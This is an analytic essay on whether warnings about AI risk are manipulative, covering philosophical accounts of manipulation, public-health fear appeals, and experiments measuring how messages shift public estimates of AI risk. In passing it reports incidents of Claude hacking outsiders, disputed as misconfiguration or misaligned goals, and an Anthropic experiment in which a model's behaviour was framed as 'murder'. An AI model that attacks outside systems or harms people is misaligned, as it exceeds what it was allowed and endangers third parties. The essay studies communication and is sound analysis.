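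Bareis and colleagues reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support. Some papers describe the danger as arriving when machines become conscious. Nobody knows how to test for consciousness, and a system wouldn't need it to break into a computer network. But the researchers searched for papers in September 2024, so their review doesn't cover the incidents of 2026.

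The evidence supports warning people that companies are building systems they can't reliably control and that those systems are improving faster than expected, but it doesn't show that extinction is likely.

### Extinction first, or jobs and children first

People who agree about the danger of AI still disagree about what to tell the public. The Seismic team would lead with jobs and children and raise catastrophic risks later. MIRI wants to talk about extinction from the start because it considers the indirect approach less honest and less useful.

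The complaint about honesty concerns a campaigner's reasons. Everything a campaigner says about chatbots and children may be true, but listeners will assume that this is the campaigner's main concern. If the main concern is superintelligence, and listeners would feel misled to learn that, the campaigner has hidden something important. The complaint doesn't apply to campaigners who care about both issues, and the others can avoid it by adding a sentence about superintelligence.

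MIRI also says that audiences "know when they're being manipulated", but offers no evidence. The experiment comparing stories about a single victim with statistics found that the stories raised more concern, which suggests that familiar techniques still work on many people.

The complaint about usefulness is more persuasive. MIRI fears that the usual political process will weaken strong laws into "ineffective compromises". For example, a bill might both restrict chatbots for children and limit the training of very powerful models. Age checks for chatbots do nothing to prevent a superintelligence, but lawmakers who support the bill for the children's sake would probably trade away the training limit first, because nobody has told them why it matters.

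People who prefer to lead with AI's effects on jobs and children can reply that they have more allies. Sun describes a growing coalition of unions, social conservatives, environmentalists and defenders of states' rights, few of whom joined because they were worried about extinction. She says the safety community is split over whether this broad politics will distract from the largest risks. She sees a real danger of wasted effort, but thinks broad politics and careful policymaking can coexist.

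The Seismic test can't settle the dispute because it measured what members of the public found compelling. MIRI's main audience is policymakers, their staff, and advisers with national security experience who are used to thinking about unlikely disasters. These people might respond quite differently.

The disagreement is largely about which policy is needed. Campaigners can win safety tests, audits and legal liability with help from people who have never thought about extinction. But MIRI believes only a worldwide halt would be enough, and campaigners probably could not win one without explaining the danger of extinction.

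### Reassurance can be manipulative too

Defenders complain that critics are much less suspicious of calming messages, although companies can profit from those too. Calvin's list includes a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that incidents of Claude hacking outsiders were best explained by a "misconfiguration" rather than by misaligned goals. The company later backed away from this explanation. The letter may have been an honest mistake, but it gave lawmakers a reason to relax while the cause was still in dispute.

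Mockery can also calm people's concerns without giving them any reason to think those concerns are unjustified. Sun says "doomer" has become the lowest-status label in Silicon Valley and an effective insult in Washington. She worries that it steers impressionable young people away from work on safety. She also says that when she writes about what AI can do, her editors almost always ask whether it is just marketing, and she thinks this suspicion is becoming a bias of its own.

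Companies that have spent years warning people now struggle to reassure them. Their old statements are still on record, so reassurances look like reversals. Promises to cure every disease also become less credible the longer people wait. Sun thinks visible medical breakthroughs, or a clear plan for sharing the gains from AI, would do more to restore trust than any advertisement.

Reassurance can be fair if it comes with reasons people can check. METR said the risk from the July models was low mainly because their abilities were limited, so readers know to ask again when Anthropic builds a stronger model.

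## When does an appeal to fear become manipulation?

A warning about AI isn't manipulative just because it frightens people or because somebody profits from it, though critics often call it manipulative for those reasons. A surgeon who finds a tumour frightens the patient and earns money from the operation, but nobody calls that manipulation if the tumour is there. Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is, but each of the main accounts identifies a different way a warning can go wrong.

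The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) opens with the example of Irving, who wants Tonya to change her plan and has failed to convince her with reasons. He could exaggerate the plan's drawbacks, make her feel guilty or nag her. He could also heighten her fear of something about the plan until she gives in. Most people would call these tactics manipulative, but it is harder to say what they have in common.

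### Four accounts of manipulation

One natural definition of manipulation, getting around a person's ability to reason, is either too narrow or too broad. Read literally, it covers little besides hypnosis and the subliminal advertising of popular legend. It excludes a warning that AI could kill everyone, because readers know what they have read and can decide that it is nonsense. But if any appeal to feeling counts as getting around reason, then a teacher who asks a bully to imagine being bullied is manipulating the bully.

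Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar at Harvard, looks for a middle position in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (2015). He calls an influence manipulative to the extent that it doesn't "sufficiently engage or appeal to" people's capacity to reflect and deliberate. Suppose officials announce that skipping some precaution triples a person's chance of dying from heart disease. The actual increase might be from 1 in 100,000 to 3 in 100,000, which would worry few people. The announcement is true, but Sunstein counts it as mildly manipulative because the officials chose the version that sounds alarming. He deliberately leaves "sufficiently" vague, so his account works better for comparing two messages than for condemning one.

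The philosopher Robert Noggle proposed three standards in 1996: beliefs should be true, attention should go to what matters most for the choice, and emotions should suit the situation. A manipulator tries to make someone fall short of these standards. On this view, a campaigner manipulates people by trying to make them more afraid than the campaigner thinks they should be. The political theorist Keith Dowding similarly argues that persuaders in democratic debate shouldn't appeal to emotions they don't share.

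Noggle judges influencers by their own standards, so people don't manipulate others just by being sincerely wrong. On this view, a campaigner who is certain that AI will kill everyone, and tries to make others equally terrified, isn't manipulating them even if the real chance is tiny. Jason Hanna and some other philosophers would judge the campaigner by the facts instead. On their view, the same speech could be manipulative because the fear it causes is excessive.

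Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, who study technology and ethics, define manipulation as hidden influence, meaning influence that the target isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. This definition fits influence that works through cognitive biases, since people rarely notice that a vivid story has changed their sense of how common something is. It fits less well when everyone can see the tactic. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, repeats the philosopher Anne Barnhill's example of a father who tells his adult daughter that her parents "will be sick with fear" if she visits New York. He is plainly trying to make her feel guilty, and she cancels the trip.

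Klenk also describes a Twitter user who knows that the radicals she follows are trying to make her angry, and gets angry anyway. If manipulation had to be hidden, nobody would be manipulating her. Klenk worries that this definition would encourage governments to teach the public to be more alert instead of dealing with the manipulators. The definition could instead require only that the sender's aims be hidden. That would cover a campaigner who talks about children's chatbots mainly to win limits on superintelligence and doesn't admit it, but not the father, whose aim is obvious.

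Moti Gorin has suggested that a manipulator's influence deliberately fails to track reasons. Klenk's version requires only carelessness. In his account, a sender M acts manipulatively towards a person S when

(a) M uses a method m to get S to do, think or feel something, and

(b) M disregards whether m reveals to S any reasons S may have for doing, thinking or feeling it.

Under the second condition, M doesn't care whether the message shows S good reasons, though M might care a great deal about whether S has them. A campaigner could be right that AI is dangerous, want only to save people's lives, and still be manipulative in Klenk's sense by sending whichever video gets the most signatures. Klenk doesn't think such manipulation is always wrong. Parents often influence small children this way because the children can't yet follow the reasons.

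### When fear is the right response

All four accounts allow some appeals to fear. Philosophers call an emotion fitting when its object has the features the emotion responds to, so fear is fitting when something is dangerous. Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson, who did much to develop this idea, distinguish whether an emotion is fitting from whether it is useful or morally good to feel. A climber dangling from a rope has good reason to be afraid, even if the fear makes her hands shake. Similarly, fear of AI could be fitting even if people can do nothing about the danger, and it could be excessive even if it led to a good law. Campaigners therefore can't show that the fear in their message was fitting by pointing to the votes it won.

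D'Arms and Jacobson also point out that an emotion can be of the right kind but too strong. This matters for AI because the danger is uncertain. A patient who hears that an operation has a one in ten chance of killing her has good reason to be afraid, but would be mistaken to say goodbye to her children as if she were sure to die. If Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% is about right, fear is fitting but despair is excessive. If the chance is one in a million, strong fear is hard to justify. No formula converts a probability into an amount of fear, and experts disagree about the probability, so people can reasonably disagree about how frightening a warning should be.

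Sabine Roeser, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, argues that emotions help people judge risks. A calculation of expected deaths doesn't distinguish risks people chose from risks imposed on them, but indignation does, because it is a response to the lack of consent. Roeser accepts that emotions can be wrong and need reflection, as beliefs do. But if she is right, someone who feels angry at a company for gambling with other people's lives may have noticed something important that the calculation leaves out.

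Her view raises some difficulty for Sunstein's account. He borrows a popular division of the mind into a fast, automatic System 1 and a slow, deliberate System 2, and says that manipulators often aim at System 1. Fear is usually fast, so his account can make a frightening message look suspect from the start. Sunstein tries to avoid this result, and he allows that emotions might themselves be judgments of value. Still, fear can come first and lead a listener to think carefully, so a frightening message should be judged by whether it gives the listener something to think about.

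Saying nothing can also be a fault. The philosopher Marcia Baron treats manipulativeness as an excess in how much and by what means a person tries to influence others. The opposite extreme, in her account, includes failing to offer helpful advice or not trying to stop a drunk guest from driving home. An AI researcher who privately expects a disaster but keeps quiet to avoid seeming manipulative makes that mistake.

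### What public health campaigners have argued about

Public health officials have faced this problem for decades, most visibly with pictures of diseased lungs on cigarette packets. *The Manipulative Nature of Health Communication Research* states openly that "our ultimate goal is to manipulate people into practicing healthy behaviors" and calls for ethical guidelines.

Others think it is unfair to call appeals to fear manipulative. According to a defence quoted by BioEdge, a bioethics news site, fear-based campaigns "may in fact enhance autonomous choice" as long as they don't deceive people or exaggerate the risk. This is plausible for smoking, because a smoker may know the statistics without taking them seriously, and a picture of a damaged lung can make the risk feel real. Philosophers have pointed out that such pictures aren't obviously manipulative, even when they give smokers no new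 information.

The defence is weaker for AI. Researchers have measured what smoking does to lungs, but not the chance that AI will cause extinction. A smoker can also respond to the warning by quitting. A picture of a ruined city would make extinction feel equally real whether the chance was 50% or one in a million. Sunstein mentions a famous advertisement from Lyndon Johnson's 1964 presidential campaign, which showed a mushroom cloud and ended by telling viewers the stakes were too high to stay home. Nuclear war was a real danger, but the advertisement gave viewers no evidence that a vote for Johnson's opponent would make it more likely.

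Even an honest campaign can harm people. Hastings, Stead and Webb (2004), in *Fear appeals in social marketing*, list three ethical concerns:

- People most at risk may become chronically anxious.
- People outside the target group may become complacent.
- Better-off people tend to respond to fear campaigns more than poorer and less educated people do, so a campaign can widen the gap between them.

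The last concern applies well to warnings about jobs. A lawyer frightened by a forecast can pay for a course or live on savings while changing career, but a call-centre worker with two children may be frightened and unable to do either. Hastings and colleagues suggest rewarding good behaviour or using humour instead of fear. Humour might help to sell a training course, but lawmakers seem unlikely to act on a humorous warning about extinction.

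Nurit Guttman and Charles Salmon listed a broader set of ethical problems in health communication, also in 2004. The Canadian public health centre NCCHPP turned their discussion into questions for practitioners in *Guilt, Fear, Stigma and Knowledge Gaps* (2017). Some concern the message itself, such as whether it presents uncertain information as certain or might be too frightening for some people. Others concern blame, such as who the message implies is responsible for solving the problem and whether it asks people to do things they can't do. "Learn AI or lose your job" raises both concerns about blame, because it makes displacement the worker's problem and assumes that the worker has time to study.

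Officials can also mislead people by sounding neutral. Brown (2024), in *‘Sneaky’ Persuasion in Public Health Risk Communication*, objects to messages that look like balanced information but whose facts were chosen to produce a particular decision. One common trick is to describe a drug's benefit as a relative change and its harm as an absolute one. For example, a leaflet might list a 25% reduction in the risk of a heart attack and a 0.1% risk of liver injury. If 4 in 1,000 patients would otherwise have a heart attack, the drug prevents one heart attack and causes one liver injury per 1,000 patients, but the percentages make the benefit look far larger than the harm.

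Brown thinks the audience's expectations matter. People expect a used-car salesman to leave out the car's faults, but they would feel cheated if a friend did the same. An openly shaming advertisement about drink-driving may be objectionable for other reasons, but viewers know that somebody is trying to change their behaviour. By this reasoning, a protest banner about AI can acceptably be more one-sided than a research briefing, and a campaign group that publishes its case in the style of a neutral report takes on a duty to include the evidence against that case.

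### Four questions to ask about a warning

Barnhill has suggested that practical ethics often doesn't need an agreed definition of manipulation. It can be more useful to identify the feature of a message people object to and ask whether it is a problem. The different accounts of manipulation lead to four questions that a reader or careful campaigner could ask.

*Does the sender believe the claim?* This question comes from Noggle, and Dowding's rule extends it to whether the sender shares the fear. Readers can't observe either directly, but they can check whether the sender has given up anything for the claim and makes the same claim to every audience. A sender who believes the claim isn't being cynical but may still be wrong.

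*Is the fear proportionate to the evidence?* The reader has to compare the alarm the message is likely to cause with what researchers know about how likely and how bad the outcome is. The sender's sincerity doesn't affect this comparison. Timing also matters, because a danger that might arrive in thirty years calls for a different response from one expected next year.

*Does the message withhold the odds or the counter-evidence?* Every message leaves things out, so an omission is only a problem if the missing fact would change how worried a reasonable person is. A headline about a sixteenfold jump in layoffs that employers blame on AI should give the number of layoffs, but it can leave out the history of the labour market.

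*Would the influence survive if people learned how the sender chose the message?* Sunstein says that people who discover they have been manipulated often feel betrayed. Readers wouldn't mind a note saying "We chose this version because readers understood it best," but the message would lose its effect if the note said "We chose this version because it makes people overestimate the danger." Some messages still work after disclosure, though. The daughter who cancelled her trip to New York already knew what her father was doing and gave in anyway. People should therefore also still think that the message gave them a good reason.

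### Five messages compared

Four of the messages below are warnings. The fifth appeals to hope, in an imaginary advertisement where a company promises that AI will cure a child's disease. It is included because a test that flags only frightening messages would be unfair to the people who send them. The child-death campaign is also imaginary, but it follows Trippenbach and colleagues' advice to use vivid stories of present harm, however rare.

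| Message | Does the sender believe it? | Is the emotion proportionate? | Does it include odds and counter-evidence? | Would it survive disclosure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 2023 extinction statement | Most signatories probably did | Concern is; experts dispute how much | No | Probably |
| Jacob Coxon's resignation posts | Yes, and it cost him his equity | Alarm is; certainty of doom isn't | No | Yes |
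| A campaign built on a rare child death | The story, yes; the impression it leaves, perhaps not | Grief and anger are; fear that such deaths are common may not be | No | Probably not |
| Dario Amodei's forecast about entry-level jobs | Apparently, when he made it | Some worry is, mainly for people starting out | No | Partly |
| An advertisement promising AI cures | Unclear | Some hope is; hope for a particular patient may not be | No | Partly |

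None of the messages includes odds and counter-evidence, partly because most of them are very short. A test that every short message fails can't identify the worst ones. The other columns separate the messages better.

The 2023 statement called only for governments to treat the risk of extinction as a priority, which someone who put the chance at 1% could support. Its organisers said openly that they had kept it short to start a discussion. Much of its force came from its signatories, and the support of hundreds of experts is a real, if limited, reason to take a statement seriously. The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war is more doubtful, because readers know those dangers from history and may feel some of the same certainty about AI.

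Coxon's posts do well on sincerity and disclosure. His resignation was part of the message, so readers knew why he was writing and roughly what he had given up. The posts do less well on evidence, because he reported that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone this decade but didn't say how many of them believe it or how likely they think it is. A reader could conclude that everyone at the companies expects to be dead by 2030. Coxon didn't write that, but he could have prevented the misunderstanding with one more sentence.

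The child-death campaign does worst on these tests, although every word of it may be true. Its designers chose the story partly because they expect people to mistake a vivid case for a common one. The campaign fails Noggle's test because its designers are trying to instill a belief they have no evidence for. It also fails the hidden-influence test, because few people notice when they are relying on the availability heuristic. Adding the number of known cases would fix most of the problem.

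Amodei's forecast is harder to judge. The effect on employment has been much smaller so far, but a forecast can be reasonable when someone makes it and still turn out wrong. The audience knew that he runs an AI company, but many listeners probably didn't know how much the company stood to gain if investors believed him. If they had known, they might have discounted the forecast a little without dismissing it.

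Sunstein gives advertisers more freedom than he gives governments because viewers know what an advertisement is for. In advertising, he writes, "manipulation is the coin of the realm". That excuse works less well for an ad about an AI cure than for one that links a car with a glamorous party, because the parents of a sick child may delay a treatment or spend their savings if they expect a cure soon. The company may sincerely believe that AI will cure the disease one day, but leave out that most drug candidates fail in trials and that the successful ones usually take years to reach patients. People who object to one-sided warnings about AI should also object to these omissions.

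### Why a sincere, true warning can fail

The accounts differ most on senders who are honest but choose their words for effect. Drew Spartz, for example, believed in the danger he described, and the "murder" in his video's title did come from Anthropic's paper. On Noggle's original account, he probably wasn't being manipulative if he thought viewers ought to be that frightened, but on Klenk's he probably was if he would have used any title that brought in more viewers. On Sunstein's account, the answer depends on the rest of the video, because a lurid title does little harm if the next ten minutes explain what the researchers did and how artificial the experiment was.

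Suppose two campaigners publish the same true sentence about AI. One chose it because it is the best short summary of her reasons, and the other because it alarmed people more than seventeen alternatives did in testing. Klenk would call only the second campaigner manipulative. Sunstein would have to treat the two messages alike, since they engage readers' judgment to the same degree. Klenk's answer seems right for deciding whom to trust next time, because the second campaigner would have published a worse sentence if it had tested as more alarming. But if a reader only wants to know whether to believe this sentence, Sunstein's answer seems right.

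Critics of AI warnings often treat these two questions as one. They show that a sender has something to gain, or tested the message, and conclude that the sender has misled the public. Defenders make the reverse mistake when they respond to a complaint that a warning omits the odds by insisting that the sender is sincere.

Even a manipulative warning might be justified. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, an interrogator manipulates a terrorist into revealing where she has hidden a bomb in a city. Few people would blame him. Baron and others hold that the need to prevent a great enough harm can outweigh the presumption against manipulation if no better method is available. A campaigner who expects human extinction might claim the same justification.

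The excuse for manipulation holds only if the danger is real, the manipulation would help prevent it, and honest persuasion is unlikely to work. The last condition is the hardest to show. The Engagious focus groups suggest that honest evidence can persuade even people who had dismissed the subject. Anyone who thinks the stakes are enormous can also use this excuse, including an executive who believes that only AI can cure cancer and that frightened voters are blocking its development.

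Unlike the terrorist, the public hasn't hidden a bomb. Defenders of alarming messages say that AI companies are wrong to impose a risk on people who never agreed to it. But a campaigner who tricks those same people into supporting a halt also makes an important decision for them without their consent.

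## Do alarming messages distort what the public believes?

Honest and manipulative warnings about AI can each leave people with true or false beliefs, so whether warnings distort public opinion is a separate question from whether they are fair. Critics say alarming messages draw attention away from harms AI already does, make the risk seem higher than the evidence supports, and give a false picture of how AI works. A message could do one of these without the others. For example, someone who reads that AI will kill everyone might overestimate that danger and still worry as much as ever about deepfakes.

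### Extinction and present harms

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tests the distraction claim, which comes mainly from critics on the left. Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, most of them American and the rest British. They preregistered the experiments, recording their predictions before they collected any data.

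In each experiment, some participants read five headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the groups' texts would differ only in content. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing or, in the later experiments, how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter. The table shows how much the extinction headlines changed these ratings compared with the control group.

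| Rating | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28* | not measured | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18* | not measured | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | not measured | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | not measured | −0.42 | +0.11 |

An asterisk marks a result that stayed statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for testing many predictions at once.

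Five of the six ratings of immediate harms rose among people who read extinction headlines, though only one rise was significant. If the headlines had distracted people from these harms, the ratings should have fallen. One did fall in May, when people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower. The adjusted p-value was 0.051, just above the usual 0.05 threshold, so this drop deserves more attention than the paper's title suggests. But it didn't recur in the larger June experiment. June's unadjusted p-value implies a plausible range for the effect from a drop of about 0.2 to a rise of about 0.4, which is hard to reconcile with a drop as large as May's.

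The study's design makes distraction hard to detect because the researchers asked every participant about immediate harms, which brought those harms back to mind. In ordinary life, people who have been distracted from a harm such as biased hiring software aren't thinking about it at all, and they don't get that reminder.

The blog post *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* overstates the experiments when it cites them as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, more cautiously treats them as evidence against a simple version of the claim about individuals. It leaves open whether talk of extinction affects funding, regulators' attention or institutions' agendas. Hoes was also cautious, saying in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future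 Scenarios* only that discussing long-term risks doesn't "automatically" make people less alert to present ones.

### What newspapers print and legislators pass

If an editor runs a story about extinction and drops one about a biased hiring tool, readers may never hear about the tool's harm. Having people read five headlines once can't show this effect, so researchers have to count what newspapers print to test this version of the claim.

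*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) covers online news from six countries between January 2022 and October 2024, a period that includes the pause letter and the extinction statement. The researchers used a language model to find 12,385 articles that reported harm from AI and to sort the harms into seven categories. In the United States, 37% of articles covered social, economic or environmental harms, 31% covered misuse by malicious actors, about 20% covered discrimination and toxic content, and another 20% covered the safety, failures and limitations of AI systems. The safety category would most naturally include warnings about uncontrollable AI, but also stories about malfunctioning chatbots, so extinction's share was probably well below 20%. In a wider sample of news from 27 countries, existential risks ranked fifth of six categories, ahead of only environmental risks.

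These totals don't show whether extinction displaced other topics, because they don't compare coverage before and after the warnings. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) compares coverage before and after ChatGPT's release, using software that recognises the kind of situation a sentence describes. The share of articles with language of danger rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. The share of warning language tripled, while descriptions of someone already in an undesirable situation fell by about 40%. The categories don't record what the danger is, so a warning about exam cheating counts the same as one about extinction, and the researchers couldn't explain the fall. Both limits weaken the case a critic could make from these figures that coverage shifted from present victims to future threats.

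News about AI products may displace more coverage of present harms than news about extinction risk does. A 2018 study of British coverage led by J. Scott Brennen, cited by Nieman Lab, found that nearly 60% of articles centred on the industry's products, initiatives or announcements. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. The study is old, but companies have not reduced their product announcements since then.

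The record is clearer for lawmaking. Congress has been slow to regulate AI's present harms, but it hasn't been regulating superintelligence instead. ETO's *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA*, by a research group that tracks technology policy, covers 147 AI-related measures that Congress enacted between January 2020 and March 2025, most of them in defence bills. The measures mainly commission studies, fund AI work or bring people together to discuss it, and very few place concrete requirements on AI systems. They most often address harms to health or safety, to rights and to infrastructure. The law firm Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a selective list, showed one enacted law in August, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, which concerns intimate images published without consent, including deepfakes.

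Proposed bills don't show a simple trade-off between near-term and existential risk either. Tech Policy Press' *Roundup of Federal Legislative Proposals that Pertain to Generative AI Part II* found that language about both became more common in the Congress that began in 2023. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts* counted six bills on AI and jobs in the year to March 2026.

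All of these counts would miss a law that was never written. If senators would have passed a privacy law in 2023 but spent the time on superintelligence instead, the databases would look the same as if the senators had never considered privacy. A better test would be to compare how committees spent their hours before and after the big warnings, and to ask committee staff what had been postponed.

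The best example of crowding out is Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, where three of the four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to extinction and one covered democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers said that national policy and existing international talks were better places to deal with present harms. That is reasonable if those harms are dealt with there. The American executive order on AI, issued a few days earlier, did cover bias, fraud, privacy and job displacement. Funders hadn't lost interest in present harms either. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years.

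Whether extinction warnings distract legislators is therefore still largely a guess, although the summit shows that extinction can dominate an agenda.

### How worried is too worried?

Alarming messages can make people more worried about AI. In May 2024, Risa Palm, Justin Kingsland and Toby Bolsen gave about 3,000 Americans a short definition of AI. Some then read a mock news article of about 400 words on AI's benefits, while others read a similar article on its risks. Both articles covered the same subjects, including jobs, health care and education. One risk described in the second article was that students might never learn to write.

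On a seven-point scale, the article on risks lowered people's expectations of AI's effects by 0.80 points, while the article on benefits raised them by 0.40. The article on risks also reduced support for developing AI by 0.67 points and increased support for federal regulation by 0.21. It also lowered people's confidence that science in general solves more problems than it creates. This last change looks like a mistake by readers, because an article about surveillance and robots provides very little evidence about other areas of science, such as vaccines.

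Readers who hurry past a warning probably change their minds less. Palm and her colleagues excluded anyone who spent under 30 seconds on an article, so their results describe people who were paying some attention. In a 2021 experiment by Bingaman and colleagues, people saw only a picture and a single sentence. One version said that AI "could spell the end of humanity". Support for developing AI was 55% among people who saw that version and 58% among people who saw no message.

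A change in belief is only a distortion if it takes people further from the truth, or at least from the best available estimate. Suppose a message raises a reader's estimate of some risk from *a* to *b*, and the best-supported estimate is *e*. The reader ends up closer to *e* only if

e > (a + b) / 2

A reader whose estimate rises from 10% to 20% has become more accurate if the right figure is above 15%, and less accurate if it is below.

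Experts don't provide a single estimate of extinction risk to compare public beliefs against. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 5%, but the mean was 16.2% because a minority gave much higher numbers. The median describes a typical researcher, while the mean gives weight to those who think catastrophe is quite likely. Either could reasonably serve as the benchmark, so the comparison is ambiguous even when journalists report the survey accurately.

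Whether real messages seem to distort beliefs depends on which expert estimate is the benchmark. In Existential Risk Observatory's 2023 tests, articles and videos raised the public's average estimate of the chance of extinction within a century from 13.5% to 20.3%. This moved people away from the researchers' median and very slightly away from their mean, but closer to Geoffrey Hinton, who has put the risk above 50%. The comparison is rough because the questions weren't identical.

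It is also unclear whose estimates should count. People who build AI know how it works but may know little about how governments would respond to a crisis. People who study AI safety know the arguments best, but many chose the subject because they were already worried. Experts may also be open to persuasion. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) tested whether different arguments affected AI experts differently by giving each expert one of four passages, ranging from a vivid near-future scenario to a magazine article that didn't mention extinction. If experts' estimates depend on what they have just read, those estimates will be a poor benchmark for anyone else's.

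### A talk at Harvard and a test of eleven arguments

On 11 March 2026, about 180 people came to a Harvard event on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, before the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the two men's surveys of the audience before and after the event. The median estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%.

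The rise in the median from 50% to 70% makes the change look bigger than it was. Attendees picked one of seven ranges, and 50% and 70% are the midpoints of two neighbouring ranges. The median is the middle person's answer, so it can move a whole range when only a few people change theirs. Of the 89 people who answered both surveys, 61% picked the same range twice. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, so the average answer became more accurate only if the real figure is above about 54%. Attendees were also told to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded", which makes a high answer more reasonable.

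The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and its average estimate was already three times the researchers' mean before Soares spoke. There was no comparison group, and people who have just listened to a speaker may feel some pressure to agree. Newcomers changed their estimates most. Of the 15 people who knew a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been better able to engage with the counterarguments, such as the idea that models trained on human writing could understand human values more easily, but two people are too few to show that.

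Attendees also became more confident in their answers. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that people had genuinely changed their beliefs. But people can also become more confident after hearing a persuasive speaker who is wrong, so the increase in confidence doesn't show that their new estimates were better.

A more informal test found much smaller changes. Nathan Young and a colleague at the research group AI Impacts polled about 570 Americans, 500 of them in the main round. Each person estimated the chance that very advanced AI would wipe out or substantially disempower humanity, read one of eleven arguments, and estimated it again. In the main round, 65% didn't change their answer, 20% raised it and 15% lowered it. The average estimate rose by about 1.3%.

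The argument that experts are worried was the least effective at raising people's estimates. A reader of the results pointed out a likely reason. The expert estimate implied in the argument was around 5%, but people across the poll had started at an average of 24% and a median of 11%. Many were already more worried than the experts, so the number gave them a reason to worry less. If the researchers' median is the right benchmark, the argument made people's estimates more accurate because it didn't work as a warning.

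The poll also shows how unstable these estimates are. One of the eleven arguments was a control that said only that AI might contribute a lot to music production, and people rated it the third most compelling case for worrying about humanity. People gave lower estimates when they chose a range than when they typed a number. In an early round that printed counterarguments below each argument, 21 people lowered their estimates and seven raised them. Anyone who reports that a message raised the public's estimate by a few points should therefore say how people answered, because the format alone could account for a difference that small.

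### Hopeful messages move people too

The concern that fear distorts opinion also applies to hope, since both kinds of message can shift what people believe about AI. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, gave 2,142 Americans either no message or a paragraph about AI's effect on the environment. Participants then rated that effect from −100 (negative) to +100 (positive). Those who read no message gave an average rating of 8.5. A hopeful paragraph raised the rating by 20.5 points, and a worrying one lowered it by 29.4. Crediting the paragraph to a scientist rather than a news article made almost no difference.

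The messages drew on published research, but both relied on large assumptions. The worrying message said that if Google used AI for every search, it would consume as much electricity as Ireland. The hopeful one said that AI could cut energy use in American buildings by 8% by 2050. It also said that AI could help cut the buildings' carbon emissions by up to 90%, but only alongside efficiency policies and low-carbon power, which would surely account for much of that cut.

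In this case, one can detect distortion without knowing AI's real effect on the environment. That effect was the same for both groups, but the hopeful and worried groups' averages ended up about 50 points apart, so at least one must have been about 25 points or more from the right answer. The scale records a general impression, so the number shouldn't be taken too literally. Still, one-sided messages, one hopeful and one worried, pulled similar people towards incompatible views.

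The worrying message also affected people's wider views of AI, lowering their expectations of what it would do for humanity by 10.5 points. The hopeful message had no clear effect on those expectations. Brodeur and colleagues point out that the worrying text was about AI in general and the hopeful one mainly about buildings, so the difference may not mean that bad news is more powerful. People who read any of the messages also felt slightly less informed afterwards than the control group did, the opposite of what happened at Harvard. That may be a healthy reaction to learning that a subject is complicated.

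Researchers can measure AI's electricity use, unlike its chance of causing extinction, so public concern about it can be compared with data. In AP-NORC's *Public attitudes toward climate policy, technology, and the environment* (2025), 72% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about AI's environmental impact. Americans were more concerned about AI than about meat production or air travel. Livestock farming currently causes far more greenhouse gas emissions than data centres do, so people who ranked AI above meat production were wrong if they meant the damage being done today. They could still defend their answer as a forecast, since data centres are growing quickly, or as a complaint about one being built nearby.

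### Do warnings mislead people about how AI works?

Warnings often describe AI as if it were a person who schemes, wants things and refuses to obey. Critics say this anthropomorphic language makes people misunderstand the technology. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested whether it changes people's opinions. They analysed answers from 718 Americans who had each read seven or eight pages about either language models or recommendation systems, which suggest what to watch or buy.

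Some people read that nobody fully understands how models "think and make the decisions they do", while others read that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". The texts otherwise had the same content. Before and after reading, they answered questions about who is responsible when AI does harm, whether people could lose control of it, whether it will replace workers, whether safety testing works and whether AI is good for society.

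Hou and colleagues measured the evidence with Bayes factors:

BF = P(data if the text has an effect) / P(data if it has none)

A factor of 10 means the results are ten times as likely if there is an effect, and a factor of 0.1 means they are ten times as likely if there is none. When the researchers combined the results for the two technologies, the evidence favoured no effect from human-like language on 12 of 13 measures and was inconclusive on the other. This is some evidence against the claim that a few human-like verbs immediately change public opinion. But a single reading can't show what years of hearing that chatbots "think" might do, and even a tiny effect could matter across a whole population.

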